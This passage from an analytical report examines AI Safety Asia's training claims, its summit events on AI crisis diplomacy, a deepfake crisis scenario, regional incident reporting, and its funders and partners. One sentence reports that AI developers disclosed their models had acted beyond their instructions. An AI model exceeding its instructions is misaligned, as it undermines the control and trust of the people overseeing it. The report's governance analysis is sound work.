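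The Forum describes RAISE SEA in the present tense but gives no launch date and mentions no users, completed workshops or finished playbook. It is unclear whether AISA ever built the platform, so without further evidence it can only be considered a plan.

### What it means to have "engaged" 2,000 people

In its March 2026 press release, AI Safety Asia said it had "engaged" more than 2,000 AI governance professionals in 16 Asian countries since 2024. It did not define "engaged" or break the figure down by event, country or profession. The total is believable, since the roundtables alone drew more than 1,000 people and could account for about half of it. The 16 countries would include at least five outside Southeast Asia.

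Some of the 2,000 "professionals" may have been students, because students were among those who answered AISA's survey at the roundtables and the total may include everyone who attended. The total may also count people twice if they came to two events. "Engaged" could mean anything from a day of group work to an hour of listening to an online panel, which are very different as training.

Even an exact count would only measure attendance. Training affects how a country governs AI only if participants learn something, do their jobs differently because of it, and change a policy through that work. Each step is harder to show than the one before. A short test before and after a course is enough to measure learning. Finding out whether participants work differently means asking them months later what they changed, and ideally checking with their colleagues. Policy changes have many causes, so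 the best evidence would be a draft that changed after the training and an official willing to explain why.

People often fail to apply what they learn in training. GovInsider's *AI training needs to move from being product-centred to outcome-driven* cites trainer Liew's experience with courses built around technology companies' products. Learners spent about six months on the courses and took multiple-choice tests, but could not apply the skills afterwards. Those courses taught people to use software, which differs from governing it, but a half-day workshop leaves even less time to change how someone works.

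Public evidence shows only that AISA's roundtables and Kuala Lumpur workshop took place and that people attended. No published test results show what they learned, and no follow-up shows a legislator asking sharper questions or a ministry using the Observatory to write a rule. The training may still have worked, since officials rarely announce that a workshop changed their minds, and AISA may hold feedback that it has not released.

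The gap is common in this kind of work. APCICT set aside the last ten minutes of its Bangkok course for evaluation and closing remarks, which left time for a satisfaction form but little for a test. AISA could do better with little effort by emailing the Kuala Lumpur participants to ask whether they have since raised AI in a committee, requested a briefing or proposed an amendment. It could check many of the answers because parliaments publish much of what their members say and do.

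## The India AI Impact Summit, partners and funding

AISA went to the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi with a plan it had posted as a funding request on Manifund, a website where donors choose charitable projects to support. In the request, *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, AISA proposed a 55-minute "ministerial-level" session on AI crisis diplomacy, followed by two or three private calls with interested governments or institutions. Everyone who attended would get a private memo of two to four pages within ten working days.

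AISA defined success as having three or four concrete proposals under joint design with governments or institutions, with at least one backed by a senior decision-maker. AISA would then coordinate the people and funders needed to carry them out, or hand the work to someone better placed. This is a much better measure of success than the attendance figures AISA has published for its other work.

The request was for $60,000, made up of $30,000 for staff and contractors, $27,500 for activities and $2,500 for overhead. With about $100,000, AISA would also help run a reception for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The extra money would pay for travel and for staff to manage invitations and the programme. Even $60,000 is a lot for a single meeting, so the plan was good value only if the follow-up calls produced useful results.

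### Three days in February

The crisis diplomacy session took place behind closed doors on 17 February 2026. By AI Safety Asia's account, the speakers were:

- Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley
- Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador
- Yuko Harayama, who heads a Tokyo centre supporting the Global Partnership on AI
- Wan Sie Lee, the Singaporean official who had spoken at AISA's roundtables
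- Azizjon Azimi, founding chair of Tajikistan's AI council

None of the panelists was a serving minister. The funding request had listed Nezar Patria, Indonesia's vice minister for digital affairs, as a confirmed speaker, but neither AISA's later account nor the session's registration form, *AI Crisis Diplomacy*, lists him. The form lists Denmark's technology ambassador, but the later account does not. A minister may have been in the audience, but the panel was less senior than AISA had planned.

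That matters more for what came after the session than for its content. Someone like Lee, who works on AI testing and governance every day, knows more than most ministers about how two regulators could compare evidence, but a proposal needs someone with the authority to approve it.

The reception followed on 18 February at the Canadian High Commission, where Bengio presented the report with two of its leaders, Carina Prunkl and Stephen Clare. In its summary, AISA stresses the "evidence dilemma" governments face, in which acting early may mean relying on weak evidence and waiting may leave people exposed. AISA had justified the reception as a way to bring in more senior Asian officials, but its account doesn't give the number who came.

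AISA also announced a third event, to be held with the bank JP Morgan Chase on 20 February. The registration form, *Trusted AI at Scale*, lists Kenya's special envoy for technology and a serving minister of state from the Maldives among the speakers. AISA's press release of 2 March mentions only the first two events, so it is unclear whether the session took place or whether the minister spoke.

The press release doesn't mention any calls, memo or proposal either. This is weak evidence that the follow-up failed, because the memo was due on 3 March, the day after the release, and AISA had until then to schedule the calls. The memo was also meant to stay private. But a government-backed working group or pilot would be hard to keep quiet for long, and AISA would have good reason to announce one. No such project was public by December 2026, so AISA appears to have delivered the events but hasn't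 shown that it met its own test.

The summit was a difficult place to win support for AISA's work. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift in the global agenda from AI safety towards adoption and development. The United States endorsed the summit's declaration but opposed formal structures for governing AI globally. AISA's idea of informal contacts between regulators suits these conditions better than a treaty would, because it doesn't require ratification.

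### A fake video at midnight

AISA's scenario of a deepfake that damages relations between two countries helps show what crisis diplomacy would involve. AISA has not published a procedure, so the details here are illustrative. Suppose a video spreads around midnight in which a defence minister appears to order ships into waters that a neighbouring country also claims. The video is fake, but the neighbour's navy doesn't know that, and reporters are already asking the neighbour's politicians how they will respond.

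The neighbour first needs someone to examine the video, probably its cybersecurity response team or its AI safety institute, if it has one. Analysts can look for signs of editing and trace where the video first appeared, but detection tools give only probabilities, and a good fake may pass. Asking the minister's own government is often quicker, because it can find out where the minister was that evening and whether the forger altered a real recording.

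So the analysts call their counterparts in the other country. The counterparts have to send evidence the analysts can check themselves, such as the original footage, because a government embarrassed by a real video would also call it fake. Alternatively, both sides can ask a laboratory in a third country to run the same tests. Each team then briefs its own foreign ministry and armed forces. The two ministries can agree to take no action for a few hours, publish matching statements and ask social media companies to label the video.

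Officials can't invent all this overnight. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on:

- which office leads in each country, and who answers its phone at night
- how much evidence is enough to treat a video as fake
- which files the analysts may share without waiting for permission
- when a team must alert its counterpart, even if it is still unsure
- who speaks to the public

In remarks dated the day of the session, Tang (2026) proposed a regional AI crisis liaison network for this purpose, calling it "a technical hotline for the algorithmic age". It would build on two existing cybersecurity bodies, FIRST and APCERT. FIRST connects incident response teams worldwide, and APCERT gives teams in the Asia-Pacific trusted contacts in other countries. APCERT has members from both China and Taiwan, which foreign ministries would find very hard to arrange.

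There is some evidence that such channels work. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, cites the response to WannaCry, the malicious software that locked computers around the world in 2017. It says the response showed that technical experts can deal with each other outside the limits of national politics and normal diplomacy.

A hotline would help most when both governments want to avoid a confrontation and the main danger is a mistake. If one of them made the deepfake, its analysts have no reason to help and may lie. Even a correct answer can arrive too late, after crowds have gathered or a politician has made a threat that is hard to take back.

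Tang's network is the most concrete idea on record from that day. It would count towards AISA's target only if a government or institution had started designing it with AISA, and there is no sign that one has.

### Are aircraft and pandemics good models?

In its press release, AISA cites aviation, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals to argue that governments can regulate a fast-moving technology. Governments set an acceptable level of risk in these fields and make companies prove that they meet it, and AISA thinks AI "should be treated no differently". AISA also cites pandemics and cybersecurity to argue that governments already know how to cooperate in a crisis.

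The comparison with aviation partly supports the case for regulation. An aviation authority can ground an aircraft, and decades of flight records help it estimate how often a part will fail. Nobody has comparable records for the most capable AI systems, which change every few months. A government in Southeast Asia usually has no authority over the company that built the system, and once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, no regulator can recall every copy. The comparison is also little help with the midnight video, because air safety rules deal mostly with accidents and the forger is acting on purpose.

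Pandemics are a closer match for a crisis that crosses borders, but their record is less encouraging than AISA suggests. Scientists shared the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus within weeks, while governments closed borders and competed for masks and vaccines. South Africa reported the Omicron variant quickly in November 2021, and in response other countries banned flights from southern Africa. A government that expects similar treatment for reporting an AI incident may choose not to report it. Health officials also usually have days or weeks to compare results, while the officials in the deepfake case have hours.

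Cybersecurity is the best of these comparisons because it also involves deliberate attackers, little time and evidence that specialists in two countries can examine separately. But specialists can only establish whether the video is real. If the two countries were already close to a clash over the disputed waters, they would still be close to one afterwards.

Singapore has since taken up another part of the aviation model, learning from incidents. On 28 October 2026 its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He was speaking at an online meeting on frontier AI that Norway and Finland hosted for 22 countries and the European Commission. Interested countries would first agree on common categories of incident and what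 information to share, then test ways to exchange it securely before considering anything larger.

Wong wanted the pilot to cover near misses, in which a system fails in a revealing way but harms nobody. Existing rules may not require anyone to report these. He also pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from the companies developing them, although governments and businesses run into failures when they use the models. A shared record would give countries that build no frontier AI some evidence of their own.

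Such a reporting system would do little on the night of the fake video, because it collects reports afterwards. But it could make a hotline work better. Officials who regularly exchange reports get to know their counterparts, and common categories would save them from arguing about what kind of event they are facing. Reporting minor incidents also lets governments find out, while little is at stake, whether other governments will punish them for being open.

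The proposal overlaps with AISA's ideas. Chua and colleagues had recommended sharing incident records within ASEAN, and a Singapore official spoke at the February session. However, there is no evidence that AISA influenced Wong, and AsiaOne's report doesn't mention AISA. Singapore also had more obvious reasons to act. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July that their models had acted beyond their instructions, and Singapore had signed a joint declaration in September on keeping frontier AI under human control.

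### Where the money comes from

*DotAsia Foundation*, a page on the website of the philanthropic organisation Luminate, is the clearest record of a grant for AISA's work. Luminate committed $110,000 over 12 months in 2025 and classed the grant under "information ecosystems", which is closer to disinformation than to catastrophic risk.

Luminate made the grant to the DotAsia Foundation, another nonprofit, under an agreement that names AISA. DotAsia was probably acting as a fiscal sponsor, a registered body that receives money for a project and passes it on. In an earlier appeal for the policy Observatory, Lee named a different sponsor, Ashgro, which would have taken a 9 percent fee. A group with a fiscal sponsor can raise money without being a registered charity itself, which may be why it is hard to find where AISA is legally based.

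JueYan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) offered the full $100,000 requested for the summit, and Manifund marked the request "fully funded". AISA still had to sign a grant agreement, and Manifund had to approve the grant. The Manifund page doesn't show a payment, but AISA probably received the money, since it held both events. AISTOF pools money from several donors to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It has raised more than $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants.

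BlueDot gave the small grant for the Observatory's hosting. In 2024 Lee wrote that AISA was preparing an application to Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, but it is unclear whether AISA submitted it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* does not list a grant to AISA, although the list is incomplete. It does list $336,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a separate organisation. The Paris Peace Forum lists AISA's crisis-modelling project without any sum, so that connection counts as a partnership rather than a grant.

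If AISTOF paid in full, AISA's known funding is about $210,000 over two years. That would cover only a few salaries, so AISA must depend on volunteers and part-time staff or have income it hasn't made public. Its two main funders have different interests. Luminate's grant supports the societal side of AISA's work, and AISTOF's, which is nearly the same size, supports its work on catastrophic risks. This split is consistent with AISA presenting itself differently to different readers.

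### An Asian agenda with Western partners

AISA's partners at the summit contributed different things, and for some of them the record shows little beyond a name.

| Partner | Event | Known contribution |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI | Crisis diplomacy session | Russell as a speaker, and planned help in bringing together officials and experts |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) | Crisis diplomacy session | Co-host, with the same planned help |
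| Canadian High Commission | Report reception | Venue and core logistics, according to the funding request |
| Mila, a Quebec AI institute | Report reception | Co-host; Bengio, its founder, chaired the report |
| UK AI Security Institute | Report reception | Co-host, with no further details |

The request also named AI Safety Connect as a partner for the session, but AISA's later account does not mention it. Just Security's *Cyrus Hodes* describes AI Safety Connect as a group that brings together officials, AI companies and civil society for semi-official diplomacy. The group may have helped in the background or dropped out.

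These partners gave AISA advantages it would have struggled to get alone. Russell and Bengio are among the best-known scientists in the field, so an official who would ignore an invitation from a small nonprofit might accept one to meet them at an embassy. Some of the connections predate the summit, as Mila's vice president for policy contributed to the 2025 report with Brookings.

The drawback is that Western institutions may end up choosing the subject of a discussion that AISA presents as Asian. No Asian government or institution co-hosted either of the events AISA reported. The planned programme included a keynote on "Global South leadership and legitimacy", but the only keynote speaker listed was Russell, who was to build on a campaign for international "red lines" on AI. Chua and colleagues thank eight outside reviewers in the 2025 report, of whom three were at Oxford and only one was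 at a Southeast Asian institution.

AISTOF's funding could also lead AISA to focus on catastrophic risks, which AISTOF exists to reduce. Most people who answered AISA's roundtable survey wanted governments to put more into societal risks. But there is no sign that AISTOF set conditions on what AISA discussed. AISA wrote the plan and kept control of the agenda, and its scenarios began with fraud, cyberattacks and deepfakes, which Asian governments already worry about.

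AISA responds that outsiders already dominate the making of AI rules, and Chua and colleagues present their report as a way to correct that imbalance. They say governments in the region can borrow good practice from abroad as long as they adapt it to local conditions. In March 2026, AISA said that "Asia is not waiting for governance models to arrive from elsewhere."

This answer is convincing for the 2025 report, which panelists from the region helped shape. It is less convincing for the summit, where AISA supplied the Asian speakers and the setting, but Western organisations supplied the best-known scientists and helped host it. Western help would be easier to defend if an Asian government took charge of something that came out of the session, such as Tang's liaison network, and decided which incidents the network should cover.
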